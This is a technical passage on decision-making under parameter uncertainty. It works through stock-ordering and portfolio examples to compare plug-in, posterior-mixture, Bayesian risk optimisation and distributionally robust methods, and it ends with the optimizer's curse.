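An extra unit costs 3 if it goes unsold and saves 8 if a customer wants it. The manager should therefore add units until the chance that demand exceeds the order falls to 3/11, or 27.3 per cent.

Suppose demand is exponential with rate θ, so that it exceeds x with probability e^(−θx) and has mean 1/θ. The best order for a known θ is ln(11/3)/θ, which is 1.30 times the mean demand. Demand over the last five seasons totaled 100 units. The maximum-likelihood estimate of θ is therefore 5/100 = 0.05, the estimated mean is 20, and the plug-in order is 26.0.

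### The order under the mixture

The likelihood of the five observations is θ⁵e^(−100θ). The manager starts from the prior 1/θ, which gives equal weight to every order of magnitude of θ. Multiplying the two gives a posterior proportional to θ⁴e^(−100θ), which is a Gamma distribution with shape 5 and rate 100. More generally, as Wu and colleagues note, updating a Gamma prior with exponential data gives another Gamma distribution, with the number of observations added to the shape and their total added to the rate.

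Averaging e^(−θx) over this posterior gives the chance under the mixture that demand exceeds the order:

P(ξ > x | D) = (100/(100 + x))⁵.

Setting this equal to 3/11 gives x = 100((11/3)^(1/5) − 1) = 29.7, so the manager orders 3.7 units more than under the plug-in rule. The mixture has a heavier upper tail than any single exponential distribution because it includes models with a high mean demand. At the plug-in order of 26.0, the chance of running out is 31.5 per cent under the mixture, not the intended 27.3.

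The order also depends on the choice of point estimate. The posterior mean of 1/θ is 25, and a manager who plugs in that figure orders 32.5, more than the mixture order. An exponential distribution with mean 25 has the same average as the mixture, but it puts too much probability on moderately high demand and too little on extreme demand.

### What the extra units are worth

Comparing the orders requires the expected cost for each θ. Demand exceeds x with probability e^(−θx), and when it does, the average excess is 1/θ, because an exponential variable has no memory. The average shortage is therefore e^(−θx)/θ. The average leftover stock is x − 1/θ plus the average shortage, so

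H(x, θ) = 3(x − 1/θ) + 11e^(−θx)/θ.

The plug-in order has an expected cost of 78.0 at the point estimate and 112.1 when averaged over the posterior. The mixture order has an expected cost of 111.3 under the same posterior. Averaging over the posterior therefore raises the cost forecast for the plug-in order by 44 per cent, but switching to the mixture order saves less than 1 per cent.

He and Song explain in *Introductory Tutorial* why a forecast can be much more sensitive than a decision to an error in θ. The error shifts the costs of all the candidate actions, and the shared part of the shift cancels when one compares them. But in most problems the cancellation is only partial. In their example, a manager chooses the capacity of a queue to maximise profit, with an arrival rate and a mean service time estimated from data. When the true values are 1.1 and 1.4, the best capacity is 6, but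 other estimates make other capacities look best, and no amount of simulation with the wrong estimates corrects this.

The mixture order looks less attractive when the true mean demand is fixed and many managers each have their own five seasons of data. The plug-in order is 0.260 times the total demand in a manager's data, and the mixture order is 0.297 times that total. Managers who use the mixture run out in exactly 3/11 of cases, as they intended, while plug-in managers run out in 31.5 per cent. Yet with a true mean of 20, the plug-in managers pay 87.3 on average and the mixture managers pay 89.0. Both averages scale with the true mean, so the plug-in rule has the lower average whatever that mean is.

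The mixture order minimises the average cost over the posterior, but another rule can still do better at every θ because the prior, 1/θ, has infinite total weight and so is not a probability distribution. The guarantee that no other rule can do better at every θ applies only to priors that are probability distributions. In effect, the manager gives a lot of weight to very large mean demands, where the costs are also largest, and so orders slightly too much for any particular mean.

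The ranking reverses when running out is expensive enough. If each unit of shortage costs 2,997, the manager aims for a one-in-a-thousand chance of running out. With the same five seasons of data, the plug-in order is 138 and the mixture order is 298. Over repeated samples with a true mean of 20, plug-in managers run out 1.3 per cent of the time, 13 times as often as they intended, and pay 1,138 on average, compared with 894 for mixture managers. The case for using the whole posterior is strongest when the right action depends on the far tail of demand, which is hard to estimate from five seasons of data.

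### Bayesian risk optimisation

A manager who worries about having misjudged the demand rate can minimise the outer objective instead of the average cost:

min over x of ρ[H(x, θ)], with θ drawn from the posterior.

This is Bayesian risk optimisation, which Zhou and Xie proposed in 2015. Wu and colleagues study the mean, mean-variance, VaR and CVaR as choices of ρ. *A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control and Markov Decision Processes* (2024) extends the method to the two-level objective.

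To compute CVaR over the worst tenth of the posterior, we first find which demand rates give the highest expected cost for a given order x. If mean demand is close to zero, almost all the stock goes unsold and the expected cost is about 3x. As mean demand rises, the expected cost falls until the mean reaches x/2.57, then rises without limit as shortages grow. For an order of 29.7, the worst tenth of the posterior consists of all mean demands above 41.

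A larger order reduces the cost in those cases but raises it where demand is low. The minimum is where the chance of running out, averaged over the worst tenth of the posterior, equals 3/11. This is the earlier condition applied to part of the posterior, but that part changes with the order. Solving numerically gives an order of 65.9, at which the worst tenth consists mostly of mean demands above 43. It also includes 1.4 percentage points with means below 9, because the order is large enough to make low demand one of the bad cases.

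The table compares four orders. The last column gives the average cost over repeated samples of five seasons when the true mean demand is 20.

| Rule | Order | Mean cost over the posterior | CVaR of expected cost, worst 10% | Average over repeated samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 26.0 | 112.1 | 307.8 | 87.3 |
| Mixture | 29.7 | 111.3 | 294.6 | 89.0 |
| Outer CVaR, worst 50% | 41.1 | 117.7 | 263.5 | 102.6 |
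| Outer CVaR, worst 10% | 65.9 | 159.0 | 235.5 | 155.2 |

Raising the order from the mixture order to 41.1 adds 6.4 to the mean cost and cuts the CVaR by 31.1. Raising it further to 65.9 adds another 41.3 to the mean cost and cuts the CVaR by only another 28.0. An order of 65.9 would be right if the mean demand were known to be 51, whereas the data averaged 20. A manager might want that much protection if a very large mean demand would ruin the shop, but over repeated samples the rule that gives this order costs almost 80 per cent more than the plug-in rule.

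Entropic risk and EVaR cannot rank the orders in this problem, because both are infinite for every order, however many seasons of data the manager has. When mean demand is large, the expected cost of any order grows by almost 8 for each additional unit of mean demand, while the posterior probability that mean demand exceeds a given level falls only as a power of that level. This makes the expectation of exp(ηH) infinite for every η above zero. The mean of H is finite only from the second observation, and its variance only from the third. Wu and colleagues avoid such cases by assuming that θ lies in a closed and bounded set. A manager could do the same by capping mean demand, but entropic risk would then depend heavily on the cap.

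### How the margin shrinks with more data

As with the machine, the outer objective converges to the true expected cost H(x, θᶜ) as the number of observations n grows, where θᶜ is the true value of θ. Wu and colleagues show that, under their conditions, the order that minimizes the outer objective also approaches the order that minimizes the true expected cost. They also work out how large a margin each functional adds when n is finite.

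The argument has two steps. In large samples the posterior is close to a normal distribution, centred near the estimate, with a standard deviation of 1/√(n I(θᶜ)). I(θᶜ) is the Fisher information, which measures how much one observation reveals about θ. Over such a narrow range H is almost a straight line in θ, so its posterior is also close to normal, with standard deviation σₓ/√n, where

σₓ = |∂H(x, θᶜ)/∂θ| / √I(θᶜ).

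Cost is thus uncertain to the extent that it is sensitive to θ and that each observation reveals little about θ. Applying each functional to this normal distribution gives a margin on top of the posterior mean of H:

- VaR at level α adds Φ⁻¹(α) σₓ/√n, which is 1.28 σₓ/√n at 90 per cent.
- CVaR at the same level adds φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/(1 − α) times σₓ/√n, or 1.755 σₓ/√n at 90 per cent.
- Mean-variance adds w σₓ²/n.

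Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution function and density, and a level of 90 per cent corresponds to the worst tenth of cases.

For exponential demand, I(θ) = 1/θ². With a true mean of 20 and an order of 26.0, σₓ is 78.0. The CVaR margin is 13.7 after 100 observations and 1.37 after 10,000. With w = 0.01, the mean-variance margin is 0.61 after 100 observations and 0.006 after 10,000. The order that minimises the expected cost plus the CVaR margin also falls, from about 31 after 100 observations to 26.4 after 10,000, compared with 26.0 for a known mean.

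These results are for large samples, and here there are only five seasons of data. For the plug-in order, the formula gives a CVaR margin of 61, but the value from the table is 196, because the posterior for mean demand has a long upper tail that a normal distribution lacks. The results also assume that the true demand distribution belongs to the chosen family. *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) relaxes this assumption by placing an ambiguity set around the model for each θ.

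### Choosing the risk level

The margins can be interpreted using a conventional confidence interval for the true expected cost of an order, which extends a fixed multiple of σₓ/√n on either side of its centre. Minimising VaR or CVaR over the posterior roughly amounts to minimising the posterior mean cost plus a multiple of the interval's half-width. Mean-variance penalises the squared half-width instead.

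This interpretation makes a risk level easier to choose by giving it a meaning that a manager can check. For an order fixed in advance, the posterior mean cost is too low about half the time in large samples, because it is centred on the true cost. The outer VaR at 90 per cent is too low 10 per cent of the time, and the outer CVaR at the same level about 4 per cent of the time. A manager who wants a budget figure with a 5 per cent chance of being too low can use the outer CVaR over the worst 12.5 per cent. Wu and colleagues prove a similar result for the minimised objective, and the percentages are the same if there is a single best order.

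As data accumulate, a fixed level for VaR or CVaR keeps the probability of underestimating the cost the same, while the margin shrinks. With a fixed w in the mean-variance objective, that probability rises to about one half. To keep the margin at the same number of standard errors, the manager would have to raise w in proportion to √n.

A high level can distort the decision when there are few observations. Wu and colleagues warn that with about 20 observations and a level of 99 per cent, the margin may outweigh the average cost, so that the manager is close to minimising σₓ alone. In the stock problem, σₓ is zero when the order is 2.57 times the mean demand, because the expected cost of that order, as a function of the mean, is then at its minimum. With a mean of 20, that order is 51.5, almost twice the best order of 26.0. After 20 observations, the large-sample formula for VaR at 99 per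 cent gives an order of about 40, more than halfway from the best order to the one that minimises σₓ.

Wu and colleagues leave open which confidence level to choose. The level indicates how reliable the cost figure is, which is useful for a budget, but it does not determine how much extra average cost to accept for protection. To decide that, the manager would do better to compute the orders for several levels and compare what each step costs and saves, as in the table above.

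### Computing the best action

In the stock problem H has a formula. CVaR then reduces to a simple minimisation, due to Rockafellar and Uryasev, which *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (2021) also uses in extending the method to repeated decisions:

CVaR_s(X) = min over t of { t + (1/s) E[max(X − t, 0)] }.

Raising t by a small amount adds that amount to the first term and reduces the second by P(X > t)/s times as much. These changes cancel when P(X > t) = s, so the best t is the VaR. The machine of unknown grade has a cost of 100 with probability 0.18. With s = 0.2, the expression is t + 5 × 0.18 × (100 − t) = 90 + 0.1t for t between 0 and 100. It is smallest at t = 0, where it equals the CVaR of 90 found earlier.

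To find the best order, the manager draws a large sample of values θ₁, …, θ_K from the posterior and minimises

t + (1/(sK)) Σ max(H(x, θₖ) − t, 0)

over x and t together. H is convex in x, so the whole expression is convex, and a standard solver finds the minimum without having to sort the costs.

Many problems have no formula for H. The only model of a factory or a transport network may be a simulation program that returns one random cost per run. The manager then needs nested sampling, which means drawing N values of θ from the posterior, running the simulation M times for each value, and averaging those M costs to estimate H(x, θ). This takes N × M runs for each order x.

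The inner sample size M affects which objective the manager estimates. With M = 1, each "expected cost" is a single simulated cost from the mixture, so the CVaR of these numbers estimates the mixture objective, not the outer one. As M grows, the simulation noise averages out and the estimate approaches the outer objective. At intermediate M, some values of θ enter the worst tenth only because their simulated demands were unfavourable, and with many draws of θ the CVaR estimate overstates the outer objective.

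*Solving Bayesian Risk Optimization via Nested Stochastic Gradient Estimation* (Cakmak, Wu and Zhou, 2020) reduces the number of orders to evaluate by estimating the slope of the objective along with its value. In the stock problem, a slightly larger order raises the cost by 3 per unit if demand is below the order and lowers it by 8 if demand is above it. The slope of H for one θ is approximately 3 minus 11 times the share of simulated demands above x. The slope of the CVaR is the average of these slopes over the worst share of the sampled θ. For VaR, the paper uses the slope at the θ whose estimated cost lies at the chosen quantile.

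The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Draw new values of θ, and new outcomes for each.
2. Estimate H and its slope for each θ.
3. Combine the slopes according to the functional.
4. Move x a short distance downhill.

The moves shrink slowly enough that x can still travel any distance, while N and M increase. Cakmak and colleagues prove that the estimated slopes become correct on average as both sample sizes grow, with an error of order 1/√N if M grows in proportion to N. The algorithm then settles at a point where the slope is zero, which may be only a local minimum if the objective is not convex.

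### Tests of the algorithm

Cakmak and colleagues first test their algorithm on a problem with a known answer. The expected cost is θ₁x + θ₂x², the posteriors for θ₁ and θ₂ are normal with means −15 and 10, and the functional is CVaR over the worst quarter. They compare the algorithm with three standard optimisers, using 100 values of θ and 20 simulated outcomes for each, and average the results over 50 repetitions. After 100 evaluations, the algorithm's result is 0.00015 above the objective's true minimum, while the best of the other optimisers is 0.0096 above it.

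The comparison favours the new method partly because of how it uses the simulation budget. The other optimisers do best with one fixed sample, and every method run that way ends up about 0.0096 above the minimum because no optimiser can remove the fixed sample's error. The new method draws a fresh sample at each step, so its errors average out. After 10 evaluations it is still 0.0113 above the minimum, slightly worse than the best fixed-sample method.

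The larger test concerns a platform that matches customers with service providers, such as drivers, and sets a single price. A higher price attracts providers but drives customers away. The platform minimizes an objective equal to the average waiting time of the first 100 customers minus one twenty-fifth of revenue. It doesn't know how sensitive either group is to the price, but it has observed 10 gaps between arrivals for each. With the true sensitivities, the best price is 20.47, which gives an objective value of −7.160.

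In the main example the customer data happen to be misleading. The true sensitivity is 0.1, but the maximum-likelihood estimate is 0.006, which makes customers look almost indifferent to the price. The plug-in price is 211. At that price virtually no customers come, and the true cost is practically zero. The algorithm's CVaR prices do much better:

| CVaR level | Price | True cost |
|---|---|---|
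| 50% | 23.4 | −6.573 |
| 60% | 22.0 | −6.941 |
| 70% | 20.9 | −7.142 |
| 80% | 19.9 | −7.123 |
| 90% | 18.9 | −6.914 |

The VaR prices fall from 31.0 at the 50 per cent level to 20.0 at 90 per cent, and the true cost improves from −4.269 at 50 per cent to −6.924 at 80 per cent. The published cost at 90 per cent is −4.561, which looks like a misprint, because the CVaR price of 19.9 is almost the same and gives a true cost of −7.123. The VaR prices also vary more from run to run, with standard deviations of 0.12 to 0.20 against 0.02 to 0.03 for CVaR, because each VaR slope comes from a single value of θ.

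The contrast with the plug-in price is limited evidence about the risk functional, because the Bayesian method had information that the plug-in rule lacked. Its prior limits both sensitivities to values between 0.01 and 0.5, which excludes the maximum-likelihood estimate of 0.006 that led to the price of 211. A fairer test would also report a plug-in price based on the posterior mean, which is 0.052 for customers. The results are not evidence for a level of 70 per cent in general, because the CVaR price falls steadily as the level rises and passes the true optimum between 70 and 80 per cent.

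Cakmak and colleagues also repeat the exercise with 50 independent datasets of the same size, which is better evidence than one unlucky sample. The plug-in prices range up to 500, while those from Bayesian risk optimisation perform better overall and cluster around the true optimum, more tightly at higher risk levels. Cakmak and colleagues stress that a robust objective is meant to give consistent performance across datasets, and that better average performance is not guaranteed.

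This consistency requires a lot of computing time. In the main example, N rises from 100 to about 600 over 1,000 steps and M is a tenth of N, so each run of the algorithm needs about 14 million simulations of 100 customers. That is feasible for a simple queue but not for a simulator that takes minutes per simulation. For slow simulators, Cakmak, Astudillo and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Optimization of Risk Measures*, fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model, to the simulator's output as a function of both the action and the uncertain input. They use the fitted model to predict the VaR or CVaR of actions not yet simulated and to choose which combination of action and input to simulate next.

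## Ordering stock when the assumed demand family is wrong

The manager's posterior covers only the rate of an exponential distribution. If demand follows some other kind of distribution, more seasons of data make the manager surer of the rate but don't correct the assumed family.

### Why the posterior gives no warning

Bayes' rule only moves weight between members of the assumed demand family, so a distribution outside the family keeps zero weight however badly every member fits the data.

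What the posterior does instead is settle on the member closest to the truth. Let q be the true distribution of demand. Each observation ξ multiplies the weight of θ relative to that of θ′ by p(ξ | θ)/p(ξ | θ′). The average logarithm of this factor is

KL(q‖P_θ′) − KL(q‖P_θ),

so after n observations the log of the relative weight has changed by about n times this difference. Every member except the closest in relative entropy therefore loses weight exponentially fast. Berk published a theorem of this kind in 1966, and *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* proves a version with conditions that are easier to check, mainly a bounded set of parameters and a prior that is nowhere zero on it.

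If the assumed family is exponential, its closest member is the one with the same mean as true demand. Suppose demand is exponential with mean 10 in nine seasons out of ten, and in the remaining tenth a large customer raises the mean to 110. Demand then averages 20. After 10,000 seasons, the posterior for the exponential's mean is concentrated near 20, with a standard deviation of only 0.2.

Now suppose each unit of shortage costs 2,997, as before. The manager again orders 138 units, expecting to run out once in a thousand seasons and to pay 414 on average. But the shop runs out in 2.8 per cent of seasons and pays about 9,750 on average. The best order is 507 units, which costs 1,790 on average. Bayesian risk optimisation doesn't help here, because its margin comes from the spread of the posterior, which has almost gone. Comparing the records with the fitted model would expose the problem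 much earlier, but Bayes' rule doesn't include that check. In 100 seasons, demand exceeds 138 about three times, while the model implies 0.1 times.

A wrong family can also lead to an order that is nearly as good as the best one. Suppose demand is normal with mean 10 and standard deviation 10, restricted to positive values, which raises its mean to 12.9. With the original shortage cost of 8, the closest exponential distribution gives an order of 16.7, while the best order is 17.4. Ordering 16.7 raises the true cost by about 0.1 on a total of 31. The forecast cost is much less accurate, at 50, because exponential demand with that mean varies more than true demand does.

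### A worst case around every model

Alexander Shapiro, Enlu Zhou and Yifan Lin respond to this problem with Bayesian distributionally robust optimisation. They put an ambiguity set around each model in the family, take the worst expected cost within each set, and average the results over the posterior:

min over x of E_post[ max { E_Q[h(x, ξ)] : KL(Q‖P_θ) ≤ ε } ].

The radius ε sets how far the true distribution may be from the model. To solve the inner maximum, replace the limit on relative entropy with a price λ > 0 per unit. By the dual form of entropic risk, with η = 1/λ,

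max over Q of { E_Q[h] − λ(KL(Q‖P_θ) − ε) } = λε + λ log E_θ[exp(h/λ)].

For any Q inside the ball, the term in brackets after λ is zero or negative, so the left side is at least E_Q[h]. Each λ therefore gives an upper bound on the worst case, and the lowest of these bounds equals it:

inf over λ > 0 of { λε + λ log E_θ[exp(h/λ)] }.

This is the EVaR of the cost under θ, with s = exp(−ε), as Van Oosten and Wang (2026) also note in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*. The method is thus a two-level objective, with EVaR at the inner level and the mean at the outer level.

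Shapiro and colleagues assume that E_θ[exp(th)] is finite for every t. Exponential demand with a linear shortage cost violates this assumption. The cost grows by 8 for each unit of excess demand, while the probability of the excess falls at rate θ, so the expectation is finite only for t below θ/8. The formula still works because the minimum can be taken over values of λ above 8/θ. In *Decision Making under the Exponential Family*, Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025) require only that the expectation be finite for some t above zero.

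For small ε, a second-order expansion of the logarithm turns the expression into λε + μ + σ²/(2λ), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the cost under θ. The best λ is σ/√(2ε), and the worst case is about μ + σ√(2ε). An owner who knew θ would still face σ, so the margin σ√(2ε) doesn't disappear as data accumulate.

In the example with the large customer, the true distribution is at a relative entropy of 0.27 from the exponential that the posterior settles on. Setting ε = 0.27 raises the order from 138 to 250. The shop then runs out in 1.0 per cent of seasons and pays about 4,090 on average, which is less than half what it paid before but more than twice the minimum. The cost forecast is far too high, at about 17,000. The worst distribution in the ball is very different from the true one, as it gives a shortage a one-in-a-thousand chance but an average size of about 5,500 units.

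### How large a ball?

Shapiro and colleagues compare three ways of setting the radius. The first uses an estimate of the relative entropy between the data and each model, so that the ball should reach the true distribution. The second uses half that estimate. The third makes the ball only large enough to justify the right decision, by choosing the smallest one that contains some distribution for which the order that performs best on the raw data is optimal.

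In the stock problem, the third rule needs a distribution under which demand has a 3/11 chance of exceeding that order. If the chance is 0.4 under a model, the closest such distribution scales down the model's probabilities for demand above the order and scales up those for demand below it. Its relative entropy from the model is only 0.035.

Their main test uses the truncated-normal demand described above, fitted with an exponential family, and the same costs of 3 and 8. They run it on 200 datasets of 5 observations each, and again with 20 observations each. The means and variances below are for the cost under the true distribution.

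| Rule | Order (5 obs.) | Mean cost (5) | Variance (5) | Mean cost (20) | Variance (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior average, no ball | 15.5 | 35.81 | 1,119 | 32.22 | 833 |
| Raw data, no model | 16.4 | 36.77 | 1,082 | 32.20 | 754 |
| Ball that justifies the decision | 18.2 | 36.16 | 824 | 33.22 | 601 |
| Half the estimated distance | 24.0 | 41.62 | 770 | 36.19 | 485 |
| Full estimated distance | 26.1 | 43.14 | 802 | 38.62 | 479 |
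| True distribution known | 17.4 | 30.96 | 641 | 30.96 | 641 |

With 5 observations, the best-calibrated ball reduces the variance by 26 per cent, and the rise in mean cost is within the standard errors. With 20 observations, it reduces the variance by 28 per cent, but the mean cost is clearly higher, by 3 per cent. The ball meant to contain the true distribution raises the mean cost by a fifth at both sample sizes. Its average radius with 5 observations is 0.58, mostly because the sample is small, since the true distribution is only 0.15 from the closest exponential.

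This experiment is a weak test of protection against a wrong family. The exponential model already overstates the cost, so the manager hardly needs a margin. The variance also falls when the family is right. In a second experiment, with exponential demand and 5 observations, the same kind of ball reduces the variance by 30 per cent with almost no change in the mean. Any rule that orders more will tend to reduce the variance, because a unit of shortage costs more than a unit of leftover stock.

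The Gamma prior, with shape 1 and rate 1, has the same effect as starting from the prior 1/θ and observing one extra season with a demand of 1. Under the prior 1/θ alone, the posterior average would have given a mean order of about 19.1, more than the best-calibrated ball gives here, so the ball is partly correcting for the prior.

Protection also raises the mean cost more when there are several products. In a version with three products and 10 observations, the best-calibrated ball raises the mean cost by 8 per cent and lowers the variance by 42 per cent.

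Shapiro and colleagues also test methods that assume no demand family and centre the ball on the observed data. A ball based on relative entropy can then only shift probability between demands that have already occurred, and in almost all their experiments it gives a worse trade-off between mean and variance than the Bayesian method. A ball based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, also allows new demands. A Wasserstein ball of order 2, which penalises the square of the distance moved, performs better than the Bayesian method when the assumed family is wrong and worse when it is right. A ball of order 1 does not change the quantity ordered, because the worst case always moves a little probability to very high demand, which adds the same amount to the cost of every quantity.

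### One ball or many

Averaging the worst cases can, oddly, make the owner prefer unknown odds to known ones. With ε = 1.61, a machine with a certified breakdown probability of 0.18 has a worst-case cost of 98.4, the EVaR found earlier. For the machine of unknown grade, the worst-case cost is 86.5 if it is sound and 100 if it is faulty, and the posterior average is 89.2, so the owner would pay up to 9.2 to swap the certified machine for this one.

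Van Oosten and Wang prove in general that if the posterior spreads out without changing the mixture, the averaged worst case never rises. Relative entropy is convex, so the average of the worst distributions from the separate balls is still within ε of the mixture. A single ball around the mixture therefore always allows a worst case at least as bad.

They propose a different order, which separates the attitude to ambiguity from the fear of misspecification. The decision-maker first allows a range of reweightings of the posterior, then forms the mixture for each, and takes the worst case over balls around all the mixtures. With no reweighting, both machines have a value of 98.4. If the posterior weights may double, the faulty grade can have a weight of 0.4, which raises the breakdown probability to 0.26. The ball around that mixture includes certain breakdown, so the machine of unknown grade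 has a value of 100.

Their theorems on misspecification assume bounded costs, so they don't cover the stock problem. In that problem, the mixture's upper tail is so heavy that the worst-case cost over a ball of any positive radius around it is infinite. This also affects one of the two ambiguity sets that Dellaporta and colleagues propose, which is a ball around the mixture. They therefore draw a finite sample from the mixture and centre the ball on that sample, which solves an approximate problem because the exact one has no finite answer.

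Their other set contains every Q whose relative entropy from the models, averaged over the posterior, is at most ε. For exponential demand and a Gamma posterior with shape α and rate β, the average splits into two parts:

E_post[KL(Q‖P_θ)] = KL(Q‖P_α/β) + log α − ψ(α),

where ψ is the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. Since only the first part depends on Q, the set is an ordinary ball around the exponential distribution with rate α/β. A similar split holds for a broad class of models that includes the normal and the Poisson.

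For the manager with five seasons and a total demand of 100, the centre is the plug-in model, with mean 20, and the second part is 0.103. If ε is below 0.103, the set is empty. If ε is 0.173, the ball has a radius of 0.07 and the order is 32.1, compared with 26.0 under the plug-in rule. At a fixed ε, fewer data make the second part larger and the ball smaller, so a manager who wants more protection in small samples has to raise ε.

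The second set does make computation easier. It has one worst-case distribution, and the solver needs samples from only one distribution, whereas averaging the worst cases requires outcomes for each of many values of θ. Dellaporta and colleagues test the three methods on stock problems with 500 datasets of 20 observations and 24 radii between 0.001 and 1. With five products and correctly specified normal demand, both of their sets improve on the averaged worst case in both mean and variance. When demand is truncated normal but the family is normal, the second set still improves on it in both if the solver uses 25 or 100 samples, but with 900 samples all three methods perform about equally. The advantage in this case seems to come from better use of a small computing budget rather than better protection against the wrong family. Dellaporta and colleagues describe both sets as vulnerable to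 severe misspecification because they still depend on the posterior.

Their later method, which appeared first in 2025 and then in a journal as *Decision-Making Under Model Misspecification* (2026), instead centres the ball on a predictive distribution that also includes beliefs about the true distribution outside the family. It measures distance with the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages of many smooth functions under two distributions and stays finite even when Q gives probability to outcomes that the centre rules out. In the tests, the new method does better with two-peaked demand and contaminated data, while the earlier sets do better when the family is right.

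A simpler idea is to assume that a small share of future demand could come from any distribution. But if that share is 1 per cent and demand has no upper limit, the worst-case cost of every order is infinite. Chen, Berrett and colleagues, in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, address this by first using the data to learn a region that contains most of the probability.

### Sensitivity that data cannot remove

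Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, separate the two kinds of error by giving each its own ball. One ball, of radius ε, surrounds the posterior, and another, of radius δ, surrounds the distribution of outcomes for each θ, which they call the likelihood. When both radii are small and relative entropy measures the distance, the worst-case cost is approximately

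E_post[H(x, θ)] + √(2ε) SD_post[H(x, θ)] + √(2δ) E_post[SD_θ(h(x, ξ))].

The second term depends on how much the expected cost varies across the posterior. It goes to zero as the posterior concentrates, and is also zero if the expected cost is the same for every plausible θ. The third term depends on how much the cost varies for a fixed θ, so learning θ doesn't remove it.

For the manager with exponential demand of mean 20, a shortage cost of 8 and an order of 26.0, setting both radii to 0.07 gives a posterior term of about 2.9 and a likelihood term of about 37 after 100 seasons. After 10,000 seasons the posterior term has fallen to 0.3, while the likelihood term is still about 37.

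Gotoh and colleagues illustrate the result with a seller who sets a price p. Demand is normal with standard deviation 3 and mean a + bp, and the seller is uncertain about a and b. The price with the highest expected revenue is 5. At that price, the likelihood sensitivity, which is the likelihood term without the radius, is 21.2 regardless of how much the seller knows about a and b. The posterior sensitivity halves when the posterior variance falls to a quarter of its original value, and is zero when a and b are known. The likelihood sensitivity does not stay exactly constant in general. If the standard deviation of demand were also unknown, learning about it would change the likelihood sensitivity, but usually not reduce it to zero.

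The likelihood term gives the cost of an error of a given size but doesn't show whether there is an error, and the manager has to calculate the term using the demand family that may be wrong. In the example with the large customer and a shortage cost of 2,997, the standard deviation of the cost of the 138-unit order is about 2,700 under the fitted exponential model but about 78,000 under the true distribution.

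## Choosing a portfolio when returns are estimated

An investor divides wealth between a riskless account and a fund of shares. Over the last 20 years the fund has earned an average of 6 per cent a year more than the account, with a standard deviation, or volatility, of 20 per cent. The standard error of that average is 20/√20, or 4.5 percentage points, so the data are only weak evidence that the fund's expected return is higher than the account's.

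### One fund for one year

Let the fund's excess return R over the account be normal with mean μ and a known volatility σ of 0.2. An investor who puts a share w of wealth in the fund has a cost of −wR, measured against leaving everything in the account. The logarithm of the average of exp(Y), for a normal Y, is Y's mean plus half its variance, so the entropic risk of the cost is

(1/η) log E[exp(−ηwR)] = −wμ + ηw²σ²/2.

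Dangl, Randl and Zechner (2014), in *Risk Control in Asset Management*, use the same step to derive the standard mean-variance rule. The minimum is at w = μ/(ησ²). With η = 3 and the estimate 0.06 in place of μ, the plug-in share is 0.06/(3 × 0.04) = 0.50.

With a flat prior, the posterior for μ is normal with mean 0.06 and variance σ²/n = 0.002. The mixture is also normal, with variance σ²(1 + 1/n) = 0.042, and the best share falls from 0.50 to 0.476. This change lowers the risk under the mixture by only 0.004 per cent of wealth a year.

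An investor with a separate outer aversion κ, as in the smooth ambiguity model, pays more attention to the error in the mean. With entropic risk at both levels, the best share is

w = 0.06/(ησ² + κσ²/n),

which is 0.333 for κ = 30. Outer CVaR works differently, because it subtracts a multiple of the standard error from the estimated mean. Over the worst half of the posterior it gives a share of 0.20. Over the worst fifth it gives nothing at all, because the average excess return in that fifth is −0.3 per cent.

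An outer aversion ten times the inner one does well if the 6 per cent is close to the truth, even though it looks extreme. The table gives the average of −wμ + ηw²σ²/2, evaluated at the true μ, for investors who each estimate the mean from their own 20 years of data. Figures are in per cent of wealth a year, and negative ones are gains over the riskless account.

| Rule | Share if the estimate is 6% | Average cost, true mean 6% | Average cost, true mean 12% |
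|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0.500 | −0.67 | −5.17 |
| Mixture | 0.476 | −0.74 | −5.23 |
| Outer aversion of 30 | 0.333 | −0.96 | −4.96 |
| Mean known | 0.500 | −1.50 | −6.00 |

The average cost is lowest when κ = η/(μ/σ)², which is 33 for a true mean of 6 per cent and 8 for 12 per cent. So a large κ has much the same effect as a prior belief that the fund's true reward is modest. An investor who holds that belief could put it in the prior, where others can see and dispute it.

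### Holding the fund for twenty years

When the mean return is known, the share an investor holds in the risky asset does not depend on the holding period. Dangl and colleagues cite Robert Merton's 1971 result that an investor with constant relative risk aversion keeps a constant share in the risky asset, given by the same formula as the plug-in share. Estimation error makes the holding period matter, because the same error in the estimated mean applies every year.

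Suppose the investor commits to the same stake each year for H years and adds up the gains and losses without compounding. Given μ, the yearly surprises are independent and their variances add up to Hσ². An error in μ shifts the total by H times the error, which contributes a variance of H²σ²/n. The total excess return has a mean of 0.06H, so the best share under the mixture is

w = 0.06/(ησ²(1 + H/n)).

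This share is 0.40 for a holding period of 5 years, 0.33 for 10 years and 0.25 for 20 years. When the holding period is as long as the record, the two sources of variance are equal, and the investor should hold half the plug-in share.

Over 20 years, the plug-in investor, who ignores estimation error, expects a risk-adjusted gain of 30 per cent of initial wealth from a share of 0.50. Under the mixture, that share has an entropic risk of zero, no better than the riskless account. The optimal share is 0.25, which gives a risk-adjusted gain of 15 per cent. With a separate outer aversion of 30, the optimal share falls to 0.045.

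Both results depend on the investor committing to a fixed stake. An investor who can revise the stake each year learns about μ along the way, and most of the repeated error comes from later years, when the investor will know more about μ.

### The optimiser's curse

An investor who compares many funds, rather than one, will tend to pick those whose past returns were better than their true means. Smith and Winkler (2006) called the resulting disappointment the optimizer's curse. Even if the estimate for each fund is unbiased, the estimate for whichever fund the investor chooses will be too high on average.

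In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options have the same true cost of zero, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of the three estimates averages −0.85, so the chosen option costs 0.85 more than forecast on average. With 30 options, this gap grows to about 2.04. True differences between the options reduce the gap, though less than the original paper reported. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) put the average gap at 0.54, instead of 0.22, when the three true values are one standard deviation apart. The decision-maker picks the best option 73 per cent of the time in that case, so the choice can be fairly reliable even when the forecast is poor.

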